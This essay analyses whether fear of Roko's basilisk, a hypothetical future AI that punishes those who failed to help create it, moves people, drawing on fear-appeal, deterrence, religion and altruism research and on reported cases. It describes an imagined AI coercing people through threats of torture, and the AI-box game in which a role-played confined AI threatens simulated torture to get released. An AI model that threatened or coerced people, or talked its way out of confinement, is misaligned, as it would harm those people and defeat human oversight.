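Kok, Peters and colleagues reject the optimistic reading of this research in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018). They say that fear changes behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances", and that people who doubt their ability to cope with a threat react defensively. Three of them had already published a much stricter meta-analysis, *Threatening communication* (2013), which included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than thoughts or intentions. In the six studies that qualified, increasing either threat or efficacy changed behaviour only when the other was high (*d* = 0.31 for threat and 0.71 for efficacy).

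White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. The two sides disagree partly about which studies to count. Kok et al. have good reason to count only studies that measure behaviour, since many smokers sincerely intend to quit and are still smoking a month later. But six studies are very few to support a general rule.

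Both sides may be partly right. People may already know what to do even when a message includes no statement about efficacy, as drivers know that seat belts work. The effect of 0.21 for messages without such statements may come largely from people who already had a remedy in mind, in which case it is weak evidence about people who feel helpless.

Bigsby and Albarracín's newer meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), separates the two kinds of efficacy. It pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counting only intentions and behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.31. Messages that told people the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people they were able to take the action made almost no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). Effects varied by topic, from 0.55 for cancer to 0.06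 for the environment.

This result fits poorly with Witte's model, which needs both kinds of efficacy, but it isn't decisive because only one experiment in the collection had varied the two independently. The model also concerns what people believe, and a message can tell them they are capable without convincing them. The newer result is not an independent check on the older one, because Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses, and the second reused a little over half of the first one's samples and added only 15 new comparisons from its own search.

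Reviewers who count successes and failures find less consistent results. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reports that fear appeals raised people's intentions to get vaccinated in 66.7% of cases with students, 52.2% with adults in general and 40% with women, although the differences between these groups could easily be due to chance. Only five of the studies found that the effect depended on how well people thought the vaccine worked or how much they expected to benefit.

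A frightening message usually has a modest effect, and a larger one when it offers people a remedy that works. Both camps would accept that such a remedy increases the effect, but they disagree about what fear does to people who don't have one. Anyone who takes the punishment argument seriously and doubts that a donation would save them is in that position.

### What deters people from crime

Nearly all fear appeals are warnings, in which the speaker describes a harm they won't inflict, as doctors do in leaflets about cancer. Criminal law makes threats, since the state itself will inflict the harm. Criminologists have long distinguished the certainty of a punishment from its severity and swiftness, and have tried to find out which deters people most. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks certainty first, swiftness second and severity last.

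Nagin refines the finding about certainty in *Deterrence*, where he argues that the chance of getting caught deters people more than anything that happens to them afterwards. This is partly because an arrested man may lose his job and his family's respect even if the court is lenient. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises Nagin's work, calls even draconian punishment an ineffective deterrent when criminals think they will probably get away with it.

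Nagin relies on a few studies he finds especially convincing. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction meant 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes. The threat of a very long sentence deterred some people, but imprisoning those it failed to deter probably cost more than the benefit was worth.

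Other harsh threats had no effect that researchers could detect. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors sought much longer federal sentences for gun crimes, but Raphael and Ludwig found no deterrent effect. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, yet Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Hjalmarsson found that when young men reached legal adulthood, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

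Most deterrence research is about stopping people from doing something, whereas the threat from Roko's AI is meant to make people hand over money. The nearest parallel is a randomised trial of people who owed court fines. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the jail term was short. They called this "the miracle of the cells". The debtors knew exactly how much they owed, whom to pay, and that they would almost certainly go to jail soon if they didn't pay.

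This evidence bears directly on the punishment argument, in which a donor has a selfish reason to give if the chance of punishment times the harm, *p* × *H*, exceeds the cost of giving, *C*. Consider two threats:

- a 1 in 10 chance of a harm 20 times as bad as the cost of complying
- a 1 in 500 chance of a harm 1,000 times as bad as the cost of complying

In both cases *p* × *H* comes to twice *C*, so the two threats are equally strong under the formula. If people respond to *H* as they respond to prison sentences, the first threat will move them much more. Nagin concludes that lengthening a short sentence deters people at first, while adding years to a long one has little effect and possibly none. Once *H* is already large, increasing it further may not motivate people any more.

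No court threatens anyone with astronomical amounts of torture, so extending the flat part of the curve that far is a guess. The people in these studies also differ from the readers of LessWrong. Unlike a teenager thinking of stealing a car, some of Roko's readers habitually multiplied probabilities and thought this was the right way to make decisions, so they may be unusually open to a threat with a tiny *p* and a huge *H*.

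There is less evidence on delay. Although Tyler ranks swiftness second, Nagin says that it is hard to measure and that the theory is ambiguous. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but it is rational to want to get a prison term over with. A punishment decades away could therefore be unpleasant to wait for without giving anyone much reason to act today.

### Belief in a punishing God

Hell has more in common with Roko's punishment than prison does. Believers can't observe it, it may come long after the offence, and in many versions it is extremely severe. If fear of hell improves behaviour, people can respond to a punishment that is remote and impossible to check.

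Some psychologists think fear of divine punishment helped large societies to form. Cheats get caught in a village where everybody knows everybody, but they often escape among strangers, where fear of a god who sees everything can still deter them. *Religion and Morality* describes this theory, which Ara Norenzayan and colleagues have developed, and the debate about it.

Shariff and Norenzayan (2011), in *Mean Gods Make Good People*, tested the idea on students at a Canadian university. Each student sat alone in a closed room and added up 20 sets of ten numbers without paper or a calculator. The experimenters told the students that, because of a programming glitch, the answer would appear after a few seconds unless they pressed the space bar first, and asked them to press it every time. Each failure to press it counted as cheating. The students also rated how well 14 words described God, such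 as "forgiving" and "gentle" or "vengeful" and "terrifying". Those who didn't believe in God rated their culture's idea of him.

In the first study, with 61 students, those who saw God as harsher cheated less, though the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = .04). Believers and non-believers cheated about equally, on about 11 of the 20 sums. However, students rated God after they had the chance to cheat, so those who had just cheated might have preferred to think of God as forgiving.

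The second study fixed this by having its 39 students rate God online days before the test, among many unrelated questions. The researchers also allowed for differences in conscientiousness. The link was stronger this time (*p* = .004). The harshness score was a student's average rating for the harsh words minus the average for the kind ones. Each extra point went with about 1.3 fewer sums on which the student cheated.

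Fear of punishment could explain this result, but if it does, the link should appear mainly among students who believed in God. More than a third of the students in the second study were atheists or agnostics. The link was stronger among believers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .13). With 39 people, the study might easily have missed a real difference. Something else, such as a strict upbringing, might also give people both a harsh picture of God and a habit of following instructions.

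Experimenters can avoid this problem by instilling the belief themselves. In an earlier paper, Shariff and Norenzayan describe two such experiments by Jesse Bering and colleagues. Three-year-olds were less inclined to open a forbidden box after an adult told them that an invisible "Princess Alice" was in the room. College students were less willing to cheat on a computer test if someone had casually mentioned that a graduate student's ghost had been seen there. These experiments are better evidence that beliefs about unseen beings can change behaviour, but both beings were supposed to be in the room. A future AI isn't watching anybody yet, although it might later reconstruct what they did.

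Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, found that crime rates were lower in countries where more people believed in hell and higher where more people believed in heaven. Both links remained after they controlled for many other differences between countries, and both were stronger than the links between crime and national income or inequality. This fits the cheating studies, in which people who saw God as kind cheated more than those who saw God as harsh.

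However, countries that differ in their beliefs about hell also differ in their policing, family life and history, and no study can control for every difference. Most people who believe in hell presumably believe in heaven too, so the result depends heavily on the places where rates of the two beliefs differ. National figures also don't show whether the people who fear hell are the ones who obey the law. *Gods are watching and so what* finds that the databases used for historical comparisons, which are built from old ethnographies, have a lot of missing information, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories, although they do show more belief in moral punishment by gods in larger societies.

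Together, these findings are moderate evidence that a remote supernatural punishment can influence small choices about honesty. They don't show that people will make large sacrifices for the same reason. A student who resists looking at an answer only has to do a few seconds of mental arithmetic, whereas Roko's donor gives up everything she could have spent on herself. The fear may also do harm, since *The Emotional Toll of Hell* links belief in hell with lower well-being.

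### The same tests for the punishment argument

In Witte's model, most people who hear the punishment argument would stop at the first judgement. The threatened harm is extremely severe, but they don't believe it will happen to them, so they dismiss the argument or laugh at it. Even among respondents to LessWrong's 2016 survey, the audience most likely to take the argument seriously, few accepted it without qualification.

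Someone who does believe it then has to find a remedy. Roko proposed that such a person give away all her disposable income for as long as the danger lasted. That would be expensive to keep up, and she can't know whether it would be enough. She can't ask the AI whether a gift to one organisation counts, or whether some rival AI will punish her for making it. The model predicts that she will try to control her fear instead, by avoiding the subject or persuading herself that it is nonsense.

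Ignoring a health risk is bad because a tumour keeps growing whether or not the patient thinks about it. But ignoring the threat in the punishment argument does no harm, and is roughly what Yudkowsky advised. A frightened reader can therefore follow the experts' advice and easily calm herself down without donating.

The argument is even weaker on certainty. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a chain of probabilities: the police must catch the burglar, a court must convict him, and a judge must send him to prison. In Roko's chain, somebody must build an AI that would make such threats, the AI must find out who failed to help, it must carry out the punishment instead of bluffing, and the victim must still be alive or regard a copy as herself. A superintelligence might be very good at finding people out, but the other steps are doubtful. If each of the four steps had a one in five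 chance, the chain would come to 1 in 625, close to Roko's own estimate of 1 in 500. The young men in Hjalmarsson's study thought their risk of jail had risen by about 26 times Roko's estimate, and she couldn't show that this changed what they did.

The threat also lacks the informal penalties that make an arrest so damaging. No one loses a job or a friend for failing to fund AI research. If anything, donors lose goodwill by giving too much, as Roko had complained. Believers in hell, by contrast, often learn about it from their parents, hear about it repeatedly among people who share the belief, and have rules to follow and a way to make amends if they break them.

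A close group of people who all accepted the punishment argument could remind each other of the threat, agree on what counts as helping, and praise those who helped. The argument would then be more likely to change their behavior, even though the AI would be no more likely to exist.

The table compares an ordinary health warning, belief in hell, and the punishment argument. Nobody has measured the three on a common scale, so the ratings are inferences from the research above and the terms of Roko's argument. They assume that the believer in hell is committed and that the reader of the AI argument is worried but unsure.

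| | Ordinary health warning | Belief in hell | Punishment argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certainty** | Moderate: the harm is real, but many people escape it | High for the believer, though she may hope for forgiveness | Very low: several doubtful steps must all come true |
| **Delay** | Days to decades | Until after death | Unknown, probably decades, possibly after death |
| **Clarity of the demand** | High: take the test, get the vaccine | Fairly high: known rules, with some disputes | Low: "help" could mean funding safety work or speeding up AI |
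| **Efficacy** | Usually high for a single act, lower for a habit | Fairly high: she can obey, or repent | Low: the cost is extreme, and nobody can confirm that it works |
| **Social reinforcement** | Moderate: doctors and family encourage it | High in a religious community | Very low or negative outside a small group of believers |

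## Whom has the fear of a punishing AI moved, and to do what?

Only a handful of people have said publicly that they feared a punishing AI, and there is no well-documented case of anyone giving money because of it. The frightened people whose reactions are on record mostly wanted to change the project, stay away from it or forget they had heard of it. Almost all the evidence comes from forum comments, a blog and news reports, so how to interpret it depends heavily on who told each story and what the frightened person then did.

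### The nightmares

In his 2010 post, Roko expected readers to doubt that anyone would take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He answered that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about it to the point of having "terrible nightmares".

This story comes from Roko alone. It can seem to have a second source because Yudkowsky copied Roko's sentences into his angry reply, and a later LessWrong reader mistook them for Yudkowsky's own words. Rob Bensinger, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, pointed out the mistake. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the story, though, and he said he removed the post partly to spare people nightmares. He was in a good position to know whether a colleague was that distressed, so his reply is slight evidence for the story.

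Roko offered the nightmares as evidence that the threat could motivate people, but even if the story is true, it is weak evidence. Someone who has nightmares may work harder, carry on as before or look for another job. The person in the story already worked for the cause, so any extra effort would be hard to attribute to fear.

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that, so far as he knew, nobody had "actually been bitten by it". He was explaining why the blackmail doesn't work, so he probably meant that no one had become the target of a real threat. People could still have had nightmares about it, so his statement may not contradict the story and is weak evidence about how many people the idea upset.

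Other accounts of distress are vaguer. One LessWrong commenter remembered a man whom the basilisk had "hideously upset", and described him as having very strong emotions and a tendency toward anxiety and obsession. He may have been the person in Roko's story. The commenter was disputing David Auerbach's suggestion, in a 2014 Slate article, that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Another commenter thought the argument could trigger paranoia in people prone to psychosis.

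These are forum users' impressions, not clinical reports. A clinician would ask how the man had been before he heard the argument, because an anxious person might have found something else to dread without ever visiting LessWrong. The argument could still have made him worse, but we can't tell from a stranger's recollection whether it did.

Roko is the only named early case. In a later post he wished that he "had never learned about any of these ideas". Another user recalled that Roko deleted his LessWrong account soon after the affair. Fear may not be the reason, since Yudkowsky had just publicly called him an idiot. In 2010 Roko had argued for changing the AI's design and said he was following his own lottery scheme. If he was, he is the closest example of someone complying with the AI's supposed demand, though his method cost him almost nothing.

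### The missing donors

RationalWiki presented the basilisk as an argument people used to win support and donations for ideas about superintelligence. In 2015 Bensinger objected that the sites repeating this claim never gave an example of anyone doing so. He thought RationalWiki had made the claim without naming anyone, and other writers had copied it. Business Insider, for instance, told readers that the moral was to help the robots or be killed. Each new article looked like confirmation, although none added evidence.

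Bensinger considered this a serious error. Accusing someone of using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than saying that he owns a website where somebody else once posted one. Bensinger worked for the organisation under suspicion, so he had an interest in clearing it. But one fundraising letter containing the threat would prove him wrong, and nobody seems to have found one. Yudkowsky's behaviour also fits Bensinger's account, because he deleted the threat within hours, while a fundraiser who hoped to profit from it would want donors to read it.

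The lack of examples is weaker evidence about individual donors. Until LessWrong lifted its ban in 2015, someone who had given money out of fear couldn't discuss it there, where others would have understood. Anyone who believed the argument also had a reason to keep quiet, since explaining the donation would expose the listener to the same threat. Once the basilisk became a joke, admitting to such a donation would have been embarrassing. The institute's accounts could show how much people gave but wouldn't reveal their reasons.

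Other biases make the fear look more common than it is. Frightened people seek out discussions of the basilisk and post in them, while people who dismissed it have no reason to. Rumours also become exaggerated as people repeat them. Nobody can correct for these biases without knowing how many people heard the argument, so the stories can't show even roughly what percentage of those people it frightened.

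The 2016 LessWrong survey counted people who accepted the argument, but people can accept an argument without acting on it. The hardest people to find are those the argument scared away from AI. If a student read about the basilisk in 2012 and decided to study something else, nobody would have a record of it.

Someone is rumoured to have given in to a similar threat, but only in a game called the AI-box experiment. One player acts as an AI confined to a computer and types messages to persuade the other, the gatekeeper, to release it. A LessWrong commenter believed that at least one gatekeeper had given in after an argument like this: if you don't let me out, I will create billions of simulations of you and torture them, and you may already be one of them.

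The commenter qualified this with "as far as I know". A player also loses far less by giving in than a real gatekeeper would. The threat was easier to believe than Roko's, because the AI in the game exists, talks to its victim and can see whether the victim obeys, whereas Roko's donor has to guess what an AI that nobody has built would want.

### Pitchforks and spite

Under Roko's original post, a commenter predicted that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" rather than more money. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."

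The mob may be a case of reactance, the urge to resist when somebody seems to be taking away your freedom to choose. A diner who meant to leave a generous tip may leave nothing if the waiter demands one, because tipping would now feel like giving in.

A commenter on Bensinger's 2015 article responded to the basilisk in the same spirit, saying that unless the AI went far out of its way to be pleasant, they would build "a paperclipper just to spite it", meaning an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The commenter was presumably joking, since a paperclipper would be a disaster for its builder too, but people sometimes accept a loss to avoid rewarding a bully.

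Roko's comparison of the expected punishment, *p* × *H*, with the cost of giving, *C*, leaves this out. If a donor also hates being pushed around, her resentment *R* is a further cost of obeying, and she pays only if

*p* × *H* > *C* + *R*.

Suppose she would lose 100 units by giving, and the expected harm from the punishment is 150 units. Without resentment, she gives. If giving in would feel as bad as losing another 80 units, she would lose 180 by obeying, so she refuses. An AI could threaten something worse, but that may also make her angrier. If her resentment (*R*) rises as fast as the expected harm (*p* × *H*), the worse threat makes her no more likely to obey.

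The mob could also have a simpler motive. People who believe that an organisation is about to build an AI that will torture people have good reason to stop it, whether or not they resent pressure. A later commenter on LessWrong similarly argued that you shouldn't want anyone to build an AI that might torture you.

If nobody can stop the project, a person acting in self-defence might give in to the threat, while someone moved by reactance would still refuse. Roko's position looks more like self-defence, since he thought people could still change the AI's design.

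In this exchange, two people said what they expected others to do, but no mob ever came. It's also doubtful that Roko won many people over. The commenter who made the self-defence argument thought Roko had converted others to his side by telling them about the danger, which made it their problem too. Another user replied that Roko may have hoped for this but that there was no sign that it had happened.

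### Ziz LaSota's fear of saving the world

The clearest account of someone living with the fear comes from Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came out of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, the social circle around LessWrong. The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe the unfriendly AIs would band together and torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

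That is almost the reverse of Roko's threat, in which a benevolent AI would punish people for doing too little to bring about a good future. LaSota imagined many hostile AIs that would punish her for continuing to try. She feared something like the rival punisher that critics raised as an objection to Roko's argument, and she seems to have found it more frightening than Roko's AI.

If she had acted on this fear alone, she would have given up the work. The quotation is in her own words, so it is good evidence of what she believed. But it shows little about what the belief made her do, because it describes only what she expected to suffer if she continued, not whether she stopped.

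The basilisk was only one of LaSota's concerns. Her associates, whom outsiders call Zizians, appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to LessWrong, saw the beginnings of a doomsday cult in the wider belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone.

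The criminal cases are a separate matter. WTOP News connects the group with six deaths since 2022. In California, a landlord died, as did a member of the group during an earlier attack on him. In Pennsylvania, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, died. In Vermont, a border agent and another member died in a shootout. In June 2026 prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents, which she denies. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder in the Vermont case.

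Prosecutors have not charged LaSota over any of the deaths, according to Moise (2026), *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, which draws on coverage in the Baltimore Banner. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition. She will represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. The judge refused on 24 November 2026 to release her before trial, according to Ngo, *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, an article openly hostile to her. An earlier article by Ngo reports that a separate state case against her in Maryland was on hold from August.

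None of this shows that fear of a punishing AI led anyone to violence. No case had reached trial by February 2026, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, so no jury had weighed evidence about motive. When the Pennsylvania prosecutor announced the charges against Zajko, he described a rift between her and her parents. A fear of being tortured for trying to save the world has no obvious connection to an attack on a landlord.

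### Staying out of alignment

One LessWrong user also described being put off alignment work, saying that the basilisk would stop them from contributing even if they were able to. They seem not to have been in a position to contribute, so the field may have lost nothing. But their first-hand statement shows that a person can believe alignment matters and still regard helping as too dangerous.

Learning more made this user's fear worse. They first dismissed the basilisk because a future AI can't cause anything in the past, though they still felt uneasy. Then they learned about functional decision theory, which is related to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, and the argument began to make sense to them. Yudkowsky's objection that no human knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it should reassure someone at that stage, but it didn't reassure them. They asked the forum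 for a very powerful counterargument and felt that nobody had supplied one.

Another user told the frightened user that being preoccupied with the basilisk was a bad use of time for anyone except a professional decision theorist. The frightened user replied that they had never had a choice about learning of it. They also avoided working through how the argument would apply to particular possible futures, partly because they didn't want to become "more deeply entangled". In Witte's terms, they seem to have been trying to control their fear instead of the danger, without much success, since they kept returning to the subject.

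The user had also looked for a way to satisfy the AI without making human extinction more likely. They thought people might build a superintelligence with nothing peculiar to Earth about it, so that it could represent the AIs of every civilisation that had thought of doing the same. Those AIs might then form a coalition that rewarded their makers, or at least didn't punish them. The user worried that designing an AI this way might make it lose valuable time. Although this was only a tentative thought, it shows someone putting effort into pleasing an imaginary AI out of fear.

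Somebody asked the same user whether any particular people were currently being blackmailed by Roko's idea or something like it. The user said yes, if that meant people trying to appease the basilisk, whether or not it exists, and added that their own post on the subject could be seen as an attempt. This is the nearest thing to an admission of compliance since Roko's lottery tickets. It is decent evidence about the user's own case, although they put it tentatively and also said they were writing in the interests of others who had thought about the argument. They named nobody else, so their claim that other people are trying to appease the basilisk is no better than a rumour.

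### Cheap gestures

Some people make much smaller gestures to please a future AI, often as a joke. The press release for the singer Grimes's "We Appreciate Power" said that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message and "be less likely to delete your offspring". Other people say "please" to chatbots and joke that they want to be remembered kindly.

The worry behind such a gesture can be sincere but extremely weak. Suppose someone would pay $10 million to avoid the punishment, and typing "please" takes a tenth of a cent's worth of their time. On Roko's comparison, typing it is worthwhile if the chance of punishment is above 1 in 10 billion, while donating $20,000 of spare income is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 500. The polite person could consider the threat 20 million times less likely than the donor does and still be acting reasonably.

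Surveys about politeness to chatbots provide limited evidence about whether fear of a punishing AI changes behavior. If a questionnaire offers fear of a robot uprising as a reason for good manners, some people will tick it because it's funny. Others may worry about hostile machines in general without ever having heard of Roko's argument. Many would say "please" anyway out of habit. Researchers would learn more by asking the people who chose fear whether they would pay a dollar a month for the same protection.

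## How does fear compare with altruism as a motive?

Suppose two people each give $500 a month to alignment research, one because they fear punishment by a future AI and the other because they want strangers to live well. The organisation that receives the money can't tell their motives apart, and doesn't need to while both keep giving. Their motives matter if nobody will know whether they gave, or if the frightened donor finds a cheaper way to avoid punishment.

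### What each motive leads a person to do

A researcher at an AI company might spend a week testing a new model and notice, late on Friday, an odd result that could point to a dangerous fault. Checking it would take the whole weekend, and no colleague would ever know if she let it go.

If she works out of fear for herself, her choice depends on what she fears. Fear of losing her job won't keep her working, because nobody will find out if she stops. Fear that AI will kill her gives her some reason to continue, but one weekend's work probably lowers her own risk very little. Fear of a punishing AI is unusual because it could motivate her even when nobody is watching, if she thinks a future AI could work out how she spent the weekend.

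She might instead be afraid for her young son. That fear would continue even if she were safe, but anything that protected him would end it, even if it left other people's children in danger.

Guilt doesn't depend on a witness either, because a researcher who went home without checking a result would know she hadn't checked it. But she could relieve the guilt without checking, by telling herself the result was only noise or by doing some easier good deed to make up for going home.

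A person who thinks she has a duty to check will do it even when nobody is watching and she doesn't enjoy it, and will stop once she has done what the duty requires. She would no longer feel obliged if someone gave her a good argument that the job was somebody else's.

A researcher who tests a model out of concern for the people it might harm doesn't get what she wants by leaving the work undone. She would gladly hand it to a colleague with better tools, though, because she doesn't mind who finds the fault. A donor who fears Roko's AI needs to have contributed personally, because that AI punishes people for having failed to help, whoever else did the work. The donor would also like a record of the contribution, so fear would be a reason to choose a less useful gift in the donor's own name over a very useful anonymous one.

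### Batson's easy exit

Most people have several of these motives at once and can't easily say which one moved them. The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to separate them by experiment. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call a motive egoistic if its ultimate goal is to benefit oneself and altruistic if it is to benefit someone else. Batson gave people an easy way to end their own discomfort without helping, to see who still helped.

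In 1981 he and four colleagues showed 44 female students a tape of an actress playing Elaine, a fellow student. The students believed they were watching live as Elaine did a memory task while receiving electric shocks. She was plainly suffering, and she explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her react badly to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

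Half the women knew that they could leave after watching two trials, while the rest expected to watch all ten. The researchers also showed each woman a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half saw values and interests much like their own, which was meant to increase their empathy for Elaine, and the others saw very different ones. The table gives the share who offered to take the shocks.

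| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed very different** | 18% | 64% |
| **Elaine seemed similar** | 91% | 82% |

The women who had little in common with Elaine usually helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching, and usually left if they could (only 18% helped), as we would expect if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. The women who felt close to her helped about equally often in both conditions (91% and 82%). Each group had only 11 women, so that difference is one person, but the difference between 18% and 91% is hard to explain by chance.

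A later experiment sorted people by the feelings they reported. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, when people had to watch every trial, those who felt distressed were more likely to help than those who felt empathy. Wanting to end your own bad feeling can therefore be a strong reason to help when helping is the only way to end it.

The main egoistic reply is that people can still feel guilty after they leave the room. A woman who feels for somebody may take the shocks because she expects to feel guilty all evening if she walks out. In-Mind's *Altruism* extends this suspicion to soldiers who throw themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. They may want to escape the shame of letting the others die, or hope for a reward in the afterlife. Archer and Gollwitzer (1981) also thought that Batson's group had left something out of its account of empathy and helping, and they studied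 the fear of being judged.

Batson's group answered with more experiments. In one, nobody would find out if a participant refused to help. In others, participants had an excuse to refuse, such as hearing that most people had said no. People who help to avoid blame or guilt would be expected to help less under these conditions, but those who felt strong empathy generally still helped.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues raised a different objection in 1997, arguing that whatever makes us feel for another person also makes us see part of ourselves in them, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. In their three studies, empathy no longer predicted who was willing to help once they controlled for this sense of oneness. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right.

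Nearly all the women who felt close to Elaine stayed when they could have left, whether they were altruists, were avoiding guilt or saw themselves in her. The disagreement about their motives therefore matters less to anyone who only wants to know who will keep helping when they could stop.

A more serious limit for AI alignment is that Elaine was one visible person, and only the women who thought she resembled them reliably helped her. Most people alignment research might save are strangers, and many haven't been born. Someone who would take shocks for a student like herself may feel little for them.

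### When a frightened donor finds an exit

Roko's donor is like the women who wanted to stop watching, because she wants to escape danger and giving money is only one way to do that. She could instead spend an evening reading the objections to the argument and decide that it is wrong. Roko, the first person to publish the threat, also proposed buying lottery tickets as an easy way out.

Let *C* be what she loses by helping and *E* what she loses by taking the cheapest escape. Let *B* be the good that her help would do for other people, and *w* the weight she gives their good compared with her own. If helping and escaping would make her equally safe, she helps only when

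*w* × *B* > *C* − *E*.

If fear is a donor's only motive, she gives no weight to the good of others (*w* = 0), so she helps only if she would lose less by helping than by escaping, however large the benefit to others (*B*). Suppose she would lose 100 units by helping and 5 by escaping, and her help would be worth 10,000 units to others. If she is moved only by fear, she escapes and saves 95 units. If she counts a stranger's good as worth even 1% of her own, she values the benefit at 100 units, which is more than the extra 95 she would lose by helping, so she helps.

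Some ways of escaping punishment would be bad for everyone else. A person who cares only about her own punishment gains as much from an AI that spares her and torments others as from one that torments nobody. She might support a reckless AI project because it promised to look after its backers, or help whichever project seemed likely to win. An organisation that recruited people through this fear would have to keep checking that its work was still the easiest way for them to feel safe.

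A person who fears extinction can protect herself only by making everyone safer, though she can still escape the fear by refusing to think about it.

### Can a threat weaken the wish to help?

Few readers of Roko's post were motivated purely by fear. Many already cared about existential risk and wanted to do good. The threat might have strengthened that motivation or weakened it through crowding out, in which an outside reward or penalty reduces a person's own motive.

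The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini's study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents who collected their children late kept a teacher at work after closing time. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a small fine at six of the centres and left the other four unchanged. Lateness rose at the centres with fines, and it didn't come back down when the researchers removed the fine after 12 weeks.

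*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes the usual explanation, which is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. A late parent was now paying a low price for a service rather than imposing on the teacher. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often, and learned from the fine that it was only a small charge.

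The original day-care study is small for the many conclusions people draw from it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) acknowledge in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* that the original data consisted only of a weekly average for each centre. Those averages can't show whether many parents became a little less careful or a few gave up trying.

A French city later got the opposite result when it began fining late parents at its municipal day-care centres. Lateness fell in the first year. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had little reason to see the extra care as a cheap service. Penalties often work, as the trial with court debtors showed, so crowding out can happen but does not always.

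In a 2003 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach tested how people respond to a threat from someone they are dealing with. An investor could send money to a trustee, and the experimenters tripled it. The trustee then decided how much to send back. In one version, the investor could announce beforehand that he would fine the trustee for returning less than he asked. Trustees returned about 40% of the tripled money when no fine was possible, about 30% when the investor threatened one, and nearly half when he could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that threats damage goodwill most when they seem greedy, and that fair threats leave it intact.

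Daniel Houser and colleagues questioned that explanation in 2008. In their version, chance decided whether some trustees faced a penalty, so those trustees could not blame a greedy investor for it. They still behaved much like trustees whose investors had made the choice. The size of the penalty mattered more. Trustees usually paid in full when the penalty was large compared with what the investor wanted back, but most returned nothing when it was comparatively small.

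These results have mixed implications for the punishment argument. The day-care fine showed parents that the consequences of lateness were mild, whereas Roko's AI threatens severe punishment. A reader who is sure of the punishment faces a penalty far larger than the demand, so Houser's results suggest that she will pay. A reader who thinks the punishment very unlikely faces a small expected penalty and a demand for all her spare income, which puts her closer to the trustees who returned nothing. On Fehr and Rockenbach's account, such a demand would also seem extremely greedy.

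The Haifa parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed, and something similar could happen to a donor who loses her fear of punishment. Suppose she used to give because she cared, then came to see her gifts as protection. If she later reads a convincing refutation of the threat, she may stop giving instead of returning to her old reason. This is only a plausible risk, because nobody has tested it on people who believed in the basilisk, and the trust experiments lasted minutes.

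### Excitement, guilt and obligation

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. They have argued about motives for years, mostly without mentioning the basilisk. They argue largely about how to stay motivated, since a person may need to work on a problem for decades.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for excitement as a motive in GiveWell's *Excited altruism* (August 2013). Finding the best way to help excited him, he wrote, and that excitement had driven the all-nighters that got GiveWell started. He denied that effective altruists suppress their passions to follow a calculation. He also said he had not made a sacrifice. He and his co-founder took pay cuts when they left finance, but they found the new work more interesting and liked the people they met through it. He hoped others would take up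 effective altruism out of excitement and not "from a place of guilt and obligation".

Some readers doubted that this was typical. One found helping somebody in person far more satisfying, so he said that sending money to distant strangers required him to put reason over emotion. Another thought it disingenuous to tell people that no sacrifice was involved. A third suspected that Karnofsky was excited because he spent his days among people who shared his values, but Karnofsky replied that he had felt the same when GiveWell was two people in different cities.

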